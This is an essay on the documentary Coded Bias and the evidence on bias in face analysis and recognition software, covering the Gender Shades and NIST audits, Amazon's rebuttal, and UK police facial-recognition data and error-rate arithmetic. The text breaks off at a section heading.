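# Coded Bias: the 2020 documentary on facial recognition, algorithmic bias and Joy Buolamwini

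## What the film shows, how it was made and how it was received

*Coded Bias* is a 2020 American documentary, directed by Shalini Kantayya, about software that analyses faces and automated systems that score people. Its central figure is Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who, as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that a face-tracking program worked badly on her dark skin. The film runs for about 85 minutes and follows her from that discovery to a 2019 hearing in the US Congress. Kantayya also tells the stories of people in London, Brooklyn, Houston, Philadelphia and China who live with such cameras or scores, or expect to.

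Kantayya uses this material to argue that these systems show algorithmic bias, meaning systematically worse errors or outcomes for some groups than for others. She also argues that a system free of such errors could still do harm by helping police, landlords or companies watch people.

### The story on screen

The film begins with the Aspire Mirror, which The Next Web's *Coded Bias director Shalini Kantayya* (2021) dates to 2015. Buolamwini built it for a class in which students read science fiction and then made something impractical. The mirror was meant to lay an inspiring image, such as a lion or the tennis player Serena Williams, over her reflection. To do that, it needed a camera and computer vision software to find and follow her face. In the broadcast version, PBS's *Coded Bias*, she recalls that this "didn't work that well" until she put on a white mask. Without the mask, the software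 mostly failed to find a face. She wondered about the lighting and the camera angle, then looked at the sets of example pictures used to train such software and found that many contained mostly men and mostly lighter-skinned people.

The scene is weak evidence because it involves only one program and one face. Kantayya adds a small observation from the shoot, quoted in Film Independent's *Sloan Summit Case Study* (2022): when she stood next to Buolamwini, the computer detected Kantayya's face but not Buolamwini's. The story carries weight because Buolamwini went on to run proper tests. She tried commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese-made Face++ on a set of faces, and it did better on men than on women and on lighter faces than on darker ones. She and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published the results in 2018 as *Gender Shades*. A second study, with Deborah Raji, then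 an undergraduate in Toronto, found a similar pattern in Amazon's software, and Amazon disputed the finding.

The film then widens its scope, and much of it consists of interviews. The *Educational Discussion Guide* (2020), a handbook for screenings of the film, identifies the speakers. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book on harmful scoring systems, worries about the power that the code's owners have over the people it scores. Meredith Broussard, a data journalist, insists that present-day AI is "just math". Zeynep Tufekci, who writes on technology and protest, explains the difference between giving a computer a recipe and letting it learn from data. Amy Webb, a futurist, compares the companies building AI in the United States and China. The speakers also include Safiya Noble, who studies search engines; Virginia Eubanks, who writes about automated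 systems and the poor; Ravi Naik, a data-rights lawyer; and Silkie Carlo, director of the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch.

The film alternates interviews with specific cases. London police testing street cameras stop a 14-year-old schoolboy whom the system has mistaken for someone else. Tenants of a Brooklyn apartment complex object to their landlord's plan for face recognition at the doors. In Houston, a formula rates Daniel Santos, twice Teacher of the Year, as a bad teacher. In Philadelphia, a risk score puts a woman with a job and two civic citations on high-risk probation. The Chinese episode differs because its subject, a woman, likes face recognition and finds it convenient. Kantayya told Film Independent that speaking out against the system there would have been dangerous, so the woman's approval is hard to read as evidence either way.

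The film's climax is the hearing of 22 May 2019 (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *Facial Recognition Technology*, 2019). Quartz reported that day that members of both parties attacked law enforcement's use of face recognition. In the film's best-known exchange, a representative asks Buolamwini whom the software works best on and who mainly designs it, and she answers "White men" to both questions. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), she asked Congress for a moratorium on police adoption of the technology until suitable regulation existed.

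Buolamwini testified as the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, a non-profit she started in 2016 to campaign against harmful and biased AI. The first page of her written statement identifies her as founder, but some summaries, including the programme notes for PBS's *Coded Bias*, wrongly place the founding after the testimony. The film has the order right, and traces her decision to start the league to a talk by O'Neil at the Harvard Book Store, on the tour for O'Neil's 2016 book.

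After the hearing, the film shows news clips about bans on face recognition in San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts. San Francisco's ban came before the hearing, and Buolamwini cites it as "recent" in her prepared statement, but the order of scenes could easily suggest that the testimony led to all three. The Brooklyn tenants then learn that their landlord has withdrawn his application. They are pleased but wary that he could apply again, and they want a state law to stop him. Near the end, an interviewee retells the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 did not act on a false warning of an American nuclear attack, when an automatic system would have retaliated.

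A synthetic voice links all this. It greets the audience cheerfully, turns abusive, and later describes itself as an "invisible gatekeeper" that decides who gets hired and fired. The voice begins as Tay, a real chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and shut down within 16 hours, after users had taught it to post racist and misogynistic messages. In an interview with Filmmaker Magazine, *Male Science Fiction Movies are About Men Having a Romance*, Kantayya said she used Tay's actual transcripts for about half the film, then had Tay "die" and replaced it with a woman's voice, a little like Apple's Siri, reading lines written for the film. She meant the narration as a nod to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though none of the high-school students she showed the film to had seen *2001*. Because the "invisible gatekeeper" lines were scripted, only Tay's part of the narration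 can be treated as a record of what a real chatbot said.

### Three tasks that the film runs together

The mask scene, the company tests and the London cameras involve three different kinds of software, and the film does little to help viewers tell them apart. The clearest guide is *Facial Recognition Technologies* (Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020), a primer for lay readers that sorts the software by the question it is used to answer.

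- *Is there a face in the image?* This is face detection. A phone camera does it when it draws a box around each person at a birthday party. It has no idea who they are. The Aspire Mirror failed at this step.
- *What kind of face is it?* Gender classification belongs here: software labels a detected face male or female. A shop might use it to estimate how many of its customers are women. Buolamwini's tests of company software measured this.
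- *Whose face is it?* This is face recognition, which compares a face with stored ones. A phone does it when it unlocks for its owner. A police camera does it when it compares each passer-by with a watchlist, the set of stored faces that the police are looking for.

The film's shift from face detection to classification is easy to miss. Buolamwini explains that after the mask she decided to see whether other companies' software would *detect* her face, and a sentence later she reports how well it performed on men and women, which is classification. Publicity for the film blurred the distinction further. The press release from ITVS, the broadcaster's partner, *Critically Acclaimed Coded Bias to Premiere on PBS* (2021), stated that the algorithm could not accurately "detect" dark-skinned faces or women. The PBS notes are more careful, stating that some algorithms failed to detect dark-skinned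 faces or to *classify* women. Stanford HAI's *Coded Bias* (2020) refers to "facial recognition software" that "cannot see Black faces", which generalizes from a tracking problem in one art project to a different task.

The distinction matters because the errors do different damage. When detection fails, the software has no face to compare, so the person will walk past a police van unnoticed. In the London schoolboy's case, the software detected his face but made a false match, meaning it wrongly identified two images of different people as the same person. Neither the mask scene nor a test of gender labels can by itself explain that error. Finding out whether recognition software makes more false matches for Black people requires testing its ability to match faces.

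False matches also depend on the match threshold, a setting that the operator can change. Recognition software calculates how similar two faces are and reports a match when the score passes the threshold. If two photographs score 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system reports a match with the threshold at 0.80 but not at 0.90. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed ones, so an error rate quoted without its threshold is incomplete. Raising the threshold on a phone lets fewer strangers in but makes the owner type the passcode more often. With a police camera, fewer innocent people are stopped, but more wanted people are missed.

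Buolamwini testified to Congress that face recognition is only one of several face-analysis tasks, and she asked for rules that would cover the others too.

### How Kantayya made it, and who paid

Kantayya's earlier feature, *Catching the Sun*, was about solar power, and she came to AI as a science fiction fan with no training in data science. She told Martin (2020), in *Shalini Kantayya shows how sci-fi is becoming reality in her AI doc*, that she had started from Buolamwini's TED talk and O'Neil's book. O'Neil's book also influenced the League. For about two years Kantayya avoided discussing the project at parties because she found it so hard to explain, according to Independent Lens' *“Coded Bias” Explores Blurring of Real and Imagined Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The film's working title was *Racist Robots*.

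Kantayya began with about four interviews and no plot. She told Filmmaker Magazine that she did not think she had a documentary until Buolamwini went to Washington for the hearing. Afterwards she had "a beginning, middle, end" and a character who had gone on a journey. That helps to explain why the bans and the tenants' victory form the last act of a story about one person's campaign.

The street scenes, which include the film's most damning footage of police face recognition, were shot in Britain because Kantayya could not get equivalent ones in the United States. The London police were comparatively open about their trials. Kantayya told Martin that the police informed human rights observers about the trials, so a film crew could watch too.

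Kantayya has described the film as "100% funded by foundations", and the available credits fit that. Sloan Film Summit's *Coded Bias* records a 2020 grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Rotten Tomatoes' *Coded Bias* lists Kantayya's 7th Empire Media, Chicken & Egg Pictures and the Ford Foundation's JustFilms programme as production companies. The non-profit Women Make Movies received tax-deductible donations on the film's behalf.

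The Algorithmic Justice League promoted *Coded Bias* on its website, where it urged visitors to host screenings, described the film as following the League's push for legislation, and asked for money to continue. Gaurav Pai, an academic reviewer, called Buolamwini the force behind the making of the film, through the League. The credits don't support this. ITVS names Kantayya as director and producer and Sabine Hoffman as co-producer, and the League is not among the production companies. The film and the League are indirectly linked by funding, since the Ford and Sloan foundations have supported both. *Coded Bias* is best described as an independent film but not a neutral one, since it is sympathetic to Buolamwini, who had a cause to advance through it.

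### Release and reception

The film premiered in January 2020 in the U.S. Documentary Competition at the Sundance Film Festival. Kantayya considered that version unfinished. She recut it after watching it with audiences and completed the director's cut in June for the Human Rights Watch festival in New York, so the earliest reviews describe a somewhat different film. Because the pandemic kept it out of ordinary cinemas, it opened online on 11 November 2020 through the Metrograph in New York. A wider run followed from 18 November, as Kendall announced in *‘Coded Bias’ Exposes the Tech Made without Women and People of Color*, and more than 80 independent cinemas eventually offered the film online. PBS broadcast it on 22 March 2021 in the series *Independent Lens*, and Netflix released it worldwide on 5 April.

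The film received more nominations than major prizes. Its nominations included a Critics' Choice award for best science documentary, an Emmy for outstanding science and technology documentary and, according to ITVS, an NAACP Image Award. It won best international documentary at the Calgary International Film Festival.

All 49 critics' reviews counted on Rotten Tomatoes in November 2026 were favourable. The resulting 100% is the share of favourable reviews, so a mildly positive review counts as much as a glowing one. Metacritic, which averages critics' scores, rates the film 73 out of 100, based on only seven reviews. Audience approval on Rotten Tomatoes is 60%, but from little more than 50 ratings.

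Critics mostly praised the film's clarity. Noel Murray of the *Los Angeles Times*, quoted by Independent Lens, praised Kantayya for breaking a huge and frightening subject into small morality tales that anyone can follow. Devika Girish of the *New York Times* admired how the film moves between practical and political criticism, and its point that even perfect technology would threaten people's liberties. Kantayya recalled that people at every public Sundance screening asked why the scientists were mostly women. Kendall reports that she answered at the premiere, "I couldn't find any qualified men."

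The complaints are mostly about what the film gave up for that clarity. Ashley Sosa, who gave it two and a half stars out of five in *Video Librarian*, wrote that it keeps technical detail to a minimum, though she acknowledged that some viewers would welcome this. Annlee Ellingson of *CineWomen* thought the topic far too big for one short film and said it struggles to connect its various issues. Kantayya might partly agree, since she has said that she cut enough material for a whole series on health care, hiring and prison sentencing. The confusion between detection, classification and recognition suggests that Sosa and Ellingson had a point. A minute spent explaining the difference would have told viewers which of the film's stories Buolamwini's measurements are relevant to.

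In *Algorithms Aren't the Real Problem; Culture is*, Massanari thought the film an excellent introduction but "a bit simplistic at times". Her most searching criticism was that Kantayya had not set Buolamwini's work within the much longer history of racial bias in photography and film. Without that history, she argued, viewers may think the problem is new. She is right about photography, but the film does include some history. In a South African scene, a speaker recalls policemen who could stop anyone because of their appearance and demand to see a pass. That memory concerns the control of people's movement, which would be just as troubling if every pass had been in order.

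## Is face software biased? The audits and the companies' reply

The film's first claim is that software trained on pictures of mostly light-skinned men will work worse on everyone else, and that the companies selling it missed the problem because they did not look. Some evidence for the second part comes from inside the industry. In June 2019 Buolamwini told the House science committee what people at several companies had said to her after her first results came out. One company's head of quality assurance regretted not testing on darker faces, which would have taken more effort than the company thought it needed to sell the product. Elsewhere, junior staff had seen signs of trouble that their managers did not treat as a priority. In some firms, executives of colour knew about the problem from experience, but their products were still biased because the available models and data were. These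 are anonymous anecdotes retold by a campaigner, though the last one complicates her own argument for more diverse teams, which is some reason to trust it.

Evidence for the first part is harder to get, because companies rarely disclose what they train on. The film's clearest example is a hiring tool rather than face software. Amazon trained the experimental tool on ten years of its own hiring data, and a speaker in the film overstates the result by saying it "rejected all résumés from women". Jeffrey Dastin broke the story for Reuters in 2018. According to Buolamwini's summary of his report for the committee, the tool ranked a résumé lower if it contained the word "women's" or the names of certain women's colleges, so a woman whose résumé contained neither would have avoided both penalties. The accurate version still supports Kantayya's argument, because it shows software picking up a past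 preference for men through indirect clues.

### How the first audit worked

Buolamwini wondered why she kept hearing about breakthroughs in software that failed on her own face. The test sets explained much of the discrepancy. In 2014, Facebook researchers reported 97.35% accuracy on a standard collection of celebrity photographs, but that collection was about 77.5% male and 83.5% White.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) labelled the skin type of the people in two more test sets. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, which the US government had designed to be geographically diverse, and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, so a program could get every one of them wrong and still score above 95%.

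They therefore built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the countries' populations are towards opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. Most of the portraits were posed and evenly lit, which should have made the task easy.

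Buolamwini and Gebru classified skin using the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six steps and is used by dermatologists to judge the risk of skin cancer. Three people labelled the photographs and a dermatologist made the final decision. Buolamwini and Gebru then grouped types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker", because a label judged from a photograph could easily be one step off. They preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many shades. They judged gender from names, titles and appearance, and used only two labels because the products did.

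In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classification software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The error rates were:

| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Two of the systems did even worse on women with the darkest skin, type VI. The World Economic Forum's *AI facial recognition works better for white skin* (2018) puts the error rates at 46.5% and 46.8%, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

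Picture quality looks like a poor explanation for the gap in error rates. Some of the African portraits were worse photographs, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's software made no mistakes there on men or lighter women, but got 23.8% of darker women wrong. Only 91 of the 437 South Africans were lighter-skinned, so the perfect scores for lighter-skinned people are based on a small sample.

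It is much less clear whether skin tone itself causes the errors. Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men, so dark skin alone cannot explain its mistakes. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go along with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were scarce in the training data. A classifier that had learned to associate long hair with women, for example, would make mistakes about women with short hair whatever their skin colour. The audit showed which groups were misclassified most often, but it could not establish why, since none of the three companies had published what data it used for training.

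### What changed after the companies were named

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, though the abstract gives these figures as percentages. IBM's rate fell 17.7 points, from 34.7% to about 17%, which cut its errors roughly in half. Face++'s rate fell to about 4% and Microsoft's to about 1.5%.

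The gap shrank so much in little over a year that optics cannot have made it inevitable. IBM and Microsoft both credited better training data, which is decent support for the film's explanation, though outsiders could not separate the effect of the new data from that of anything else the companies had changed. *Gender Shades* contained enough detail for anyone to rebuild the test, so the companies may also have tuned their products to this kind of portrait.

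Collecting more data can raise problems of consent. IBM later assembled a large and varied set of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to help train face recognition. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), including Buolamwini, later warned that well-intentioned audits can harm the people they are supposed to protect.

The follow-up also covered two companies that the first audit had left out. Kairos misclassified 22.50% of darker-skinned women and Amazon 31.37%. Amazon's overall error rate was only 8.66%, but errors on darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3% of the test set, accounted for about 6.7 of those 8.66 points. The error rate for everyone else works out to roughly 2.5%. On a test set with IJB-A's mix of people, the same software would have had an overall error rate of about 3%, which would have nearly hidden its failure on darker-skinned women.

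The named companies had improved, while Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, performed much as the named companies had a year earlier. Public naming may well explain the difference, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the comparison cannot show how much they had improved without it.

### Amazon's reply

IBM had responded to the first audit with a new version of its software and its own test results. Amazon instead attacked the research, as Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019) recounts. Buolamwini had emailed Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, the previous summer.

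Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made the company's fullest case in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He argued that Rekognition's face analysis and face recognition are separate features with different technology and training data, so errors in guessing gender are no evidence of how well the software matches faces. He added that the researchers had tested an old version, which Amazon had since improved, and had not disclosed a confidence threshold. Police, he wrote, should act only on matches with at least 99% confidence, and even then treat them as one piece of evidence among many.

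Wood also cited Amazon's own tests. The company had run gender classification on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. It had also compared photographs of parliamentarians with a million other faces and found no false matches at the 99% threshold.

ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, made a similar argument in its *Note to Press* (2019). It accepted that some systems had been less accurate on darker and female faces, but objected that the follow-up exaggerated the problem by ignoring how confident the software was in each answer.

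Buolamwini replied that companies should check every system that analyses faces, as Biometric Update reports in *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. She pointed out that customers sometimes keep running old versions, and asked how many had moved to the new one. She also argued that software can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, and that police may use gender labels to narrow a search. Amazon, she said, had not described the people in its test images well enough for anyone to judge its result. She later told the House science committee that Amazon's claim that her methods were unavailable was "verifiably false", and that over 70 researchers had signed a letter defending the work.

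Wood was right on the central point. The 31.37% figure is not the chance that police software will pick the wrong Black woman. But the audit does show that Amazon was selling a face product with a large flaw that outsiders could find with 1,270 photographs. That is a good reason to ask for tests of its other face products, though the audit can't replace those tests.

In the argument about confidence, both sides' numbers can be correct. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM counted only answers with confidence above 99%, whereas the auditors counted every answer. Excluding the less confident answers lowers the error rate but leaves some people without an answer, and *Gender Shades* had found that IBM's software was least confident about darker-skinned women. A fair report would give both the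 error rate and the share of each group that got no answer.

Amazon's recommended 99% threshold for police should not be read as a one-in-a-hundred chance of error. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in slides that similarity scores are not probabilities and that a threshold means different things in different products. Police also did not have to follow Amazon's advice. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition, told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." It later said that it used the results only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

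### Tests of recognition itself

In December 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) provided the evidence that both sides had lacked. The researchers tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms at NIST on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. They agreed with Amazon on one point, that the gender studies had never tested face recognition, even though people widely cited them against it.

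They then found large gaps in recognition. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. With good-quality application photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had more false matches than men, though sex mattered less than origin. Most systems apply the same match threshold to everybody, so if an algorithm tends to score two strangers from Ghana as more alike than two strangers from Poland, it will falsely match more of the Ghanaian pairs.

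Missed matches followed a different pattern. The gaps between groups were usually smaller than a factor of three, and in mugshots, white and African American faces had the fewest misses. At border crossings, where the pictures were poorer, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had more. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the page where the agency updates its comparison of algorithms, explains that misses depend heavily on photography and that under-exposing a dark-skinned person can cause them. False matches occur even in pristine pictures when an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to one group than another, which can happen if the first group was scarce in its training data. Better lighting might therefore have helped with the white mask problem, but it would do little to stop software from confusing someone with a stranger.

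The 2019 tests also contain the best evidence I know of for the training-data explanation. Several algorithms developed in China reversed the usual pattern and had low false match rates on East Asian faces.

Some of the most accurate search algorithms, however, had no detectable gap in false matches, so the gap is not inherent in the technology. And when police investigators set the threshold to zero and ask for, say, the 50 most similar faces, the software returns 50 people whoever is in the picture. Grother and colleagues point out that differences in false match rates then stop mattering. The outcome depends on the person reading the list, whose judgment an audit of the software alone cannot measure.

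### The British police database

The most detailed public test of software that police use comes from Britain. Police there use software from the company Cognitec to search for a face from a still image after a crime. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

For the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025), testers used photographs of 401 volunteers, mainly actors and extras along with some police cadets. They searched for them among about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs, balanced by sex and ethnic group. Some searches were for people in the database and some for people who were not. With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The trouble appears when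 the person is absent and the software should return nobody:

| Match threshold | Person found when present | False match: White | False match: Asian | False match: Black men | False match: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

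The results here support Amazon's point about thresholds. At 0.90, the software makes no false matches for any group, but it misses about 8% of the people the police want. It found 98% of Asian subjects at that setting but only 87% of Black subjects. The Home Office reports that at the setting police use, the software finds over 99% of people who are in the database. In the laboratory's test, reaching that rate took a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests that everyday searches fall in the range where the gaps between groups are wide.

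In the table, Black women had about 25 times the false match rate of Black men at 0.80, and it is hard to see how skin colour could produce that difference. The 9.9% rate for Black women is a rough estimate because it is based on only 60 volunteers, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The problem seems to lie in how this algorithm represents Black women's faces, much as in *Gender Shades*, though the task is different.

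The laboratory adds that the choice of whom to search for can skew the results more than the algorithm does. Most wrong candidates come from the same group as the person in the search image, so a police force that mostly searches for young Black men will mostly get young Black men as candidates. The risk falls on people already in the database, who may become suspects because they resemble the person in the search image.

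The Home Office replied that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check every match, and that it had bought a replacement algorithm. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false matches for women and differences between racial groups, so the film's complaint that nobody looked for bias doesn't quite fit this case. But the data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, learned of the bias only in late 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office sooner.

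Cognitec's defence resembled Amazon's. A spokeswoman said the police were using version 5.5 and that later upgrades had significantly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. This is quite likely true, but Buolamwini had warned in 2019 that a customer can go on using an old version after the vendor has fixed the product.

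The claim that the best systems have more or less closed the gap looks strong as a statement about what is achievable. NIST found exceptions in 2019, and Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports the French company's 2022 announcement of near-identical false match rates across groups in NIST's tests. The company selected that result itself, and it covers one-to-one checks, where software confirms a claimed identity. The Home Office plans to use an Idemia algorithm in a new national matching service, and describes the replacement as having settings with no significant variation between groups.

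It is much weaker as a statement about the software police are using. In November 2026, almost a year after the Home Office announced the replacement, police inspectors reported that the search algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, adds that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead and needed further checks. The Home Office had been relying on those checks as the safeguard.

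## Surveillance and automated scoring: the objection that accuracy does not answer

Several people in *Coded Bias* would want the cameras gone even if the Home Office's replacement algorithm worked as promised and treated every group alike. One speaker in the PBS version says, "Even if I'm perfectly classified, that just enables surveillance." In a London street scene, another rejects the cameras even at 100% accuracy.

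This claim is in tension with the first one. An audit that pushes a company to fix its errors on darker-skinned women also gives the police a better tool for following them. WSWS, a socialist news site, argued that the state was using these tools in violation of people's rights and that Buolamwini's research helped the developers improve them. That is a little unfair, since her audits tested gender labels and she asked Congress for a moratorium. Someone can consistently oppose biased cameras now and accurate ones later. But the two claims call for different remedies, and a campaign that leads with errors loses its best argument once the errors become rare. Something like this has happened in London.

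### The London trials and the 98% figure

The Metropolitan Police tried live facial recognition ten times in about three years, twice at the Notting Hill Carnival, according to The Register (2019). Kantayya filmed some of the later trials. In one scene, a man pulls his jacket up over his face as he passes the van, and officers stop him, demand identification and fine him. The police objected to his avoiding the scan, so software errors played no part.

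The 14-year-old's case did begin with a false match. Four plainclothes officers took the boy, who was Black and in school uniform, into a side street, where they searched and fingerprinted him. After ten or fifteen minutes they told him he was not the person they wanted. Campaigners from Big Brother Watch, who had seen the stop, then explained to him why he had been stopped. The film doesn't follow him any further.

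A Big Brother Watch campaigner also tells viewers that 98% of matches wrongly flag an innocent person. The figure comes from the group's 2018 report *The Lawless Growth of Facial Recognition in UK policing*, which drew on more than 50 freedom of information requests. It reflects the early record of one force, London's, which had 102 wrong matches and 2 correct ones. South Wales Police, with roughly 26 times as many matches, got 91% of them wrong, and the combined rate for the two forces is also about 91%. Big Brother Watch's average of 95% is higher because it counts both forces equally. The group also put South Wales's 15 arrests at 0.005% of matches, but the correct figure is about 0.6%.

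South Wales officers asked only 31 of the 2,451 wrongly matched people to prove who they were. The force replied that no system is fully accurate and that it had arrested none of the wrongly matched people (Fortune, 2018).

When wanted people are rare, even a fairly good system can produce a figure like 98%, which sounds worse than guessing. Suppose a camera scans 50,000 faces, and 10 of them belong to people on the watchlist. The system finds 8 of the 10 and raises a false alert for one in every 1,000 of the other 49,990 people, or about 50. Officers then get about 58 alerts, of which 86% are wrong, even though 99.9% of the people who weren't on the watchlist raised no alert.

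Both percentages are correct, and campaigners and police each tend to quote the one that suits them. The 86% is the relevant figure for an officer deciding whether to stop someone, because it is the chance that the person is innocent. It depends heavily on how many wanted people are in the crowd. If 100 had walked past and the system had found 80, the same software would have been wrong in only about 38% of its alerts.

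Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray, independent researchers at the University of Essex, then examined six of the London trials and could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct (Davies, 2019). Headlines reported an 81% error rate, which counts every unconfirmed match as a mistake. The force had commissioned the study but attacked its findings when the researchers urged it to stop the trials, according to *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019).

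### The police case today

The film's 98% figure is badly out of date for London. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that in the year to September 2025, cameras scanned more than three million faces and deployments led to 962 arrests. There were 10 false alerts, about one for every 300,000 faces. At that rate, the crowd of 50,000 would produce about one false alert every six deployments. If nearly all the arrests followed correct alerts, no more than about 1% of alerts were wrong.

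These are the force's own counts, and they leave out the wanted people the cameras missed. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* adds that eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black. About one Londoner in seven is Black, so the disparity is unlikely to be due to chance, though where police park the vans and whom they put on the watchlist may partly explain it.

Sir Mark Rowley, head of the Metropolitan Police, argues that live facial recognition cameras save officers' time and help them find rapists, violent partners and sex offenders who would otherwise stay free. In the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, he cites more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024 and support from around 80% of Londoners. He stresses that signs announce the cameras and that trained officers review every alert. He thinks the remaining question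 is "why we would choose not to" use the technology.

Some benefits are easier to show than others. In Croydon, cameras fixed to street furniture scanned more than 470,000 passers-by in a six-month pilot and led to 173 arrests, according to *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (SC Media, 2026). The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find people. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026) also reports that crime in the area fell 10.5% from the year before, but this is weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime without a comparison with similar places that had no cameras. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that a £320,000 trial on the railways scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no direct arrests.

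Accuracy doesn't settle what police should do with a correct match. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, they used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 for breaching their conditions. The other 79 were presumably identified correctly, and officers found no breach. Police would call this supervision, and many people would agree, but it shows how a watchlist can grow from people wanted for arrest to people the police would like to check. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged in London were not wanted for arrest. Children had featured at least 1,600 times on the live systems of six forces, according to Liberty Investigates' *Police forces use facial recognition to track children as young as 12*. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, complains that the arrests are mainly for theft and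 that police don't use the cameras to find missing people.

Bias can also run in the opposite direction from the bias shown in the film. Essex Police paused its cameras after a study found racial bias. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* mentions a separate laboratory test in which the same technology was most likely to match Black men correctly and least likely to match white men correctly, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference were real, a wanted Black man would be easier to catch than a wanted white man because the software worked better on him.

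### When officers check the match

Human review is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with young people in areas affected by violence. The software had mistaken him for his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. According to *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the officers doubted the match but questioned him anyway, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

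In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away (Wilding, 2026, *The rise of facial recognition policing*). Choudhury told Liberty Investigates that local officers laughed when he asked whether the suspect looked anything like him (*Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*). South Wales Police has paid damages to a Black man it wrongly arrested after a face search and held for 13 hours.

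A correct match can also lead police to an innocent person if the watchlist is wrong. The Metropolitan Police says it has arrested nobody because of a false alert. But Starkey (2026), in *Police slammed for 'Orwellian overreach'*, reports that officers handcuffed Colin McMahon in Harlesden after a camera flagged him over a theft from Ikea. Magistrates acquitted him because he had been running an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting ten miles away at the time. Both accounts could be true if the camera recognised McMahon correctly and the mistake was linking him to the theft.

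In the best-known American case, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches in January 2020, the month the film premiered. Software had matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry shop video. The city paid him $300,000 in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer make arrests based on a face match alone.

### A doorway in Brooklyn and a score in Houston

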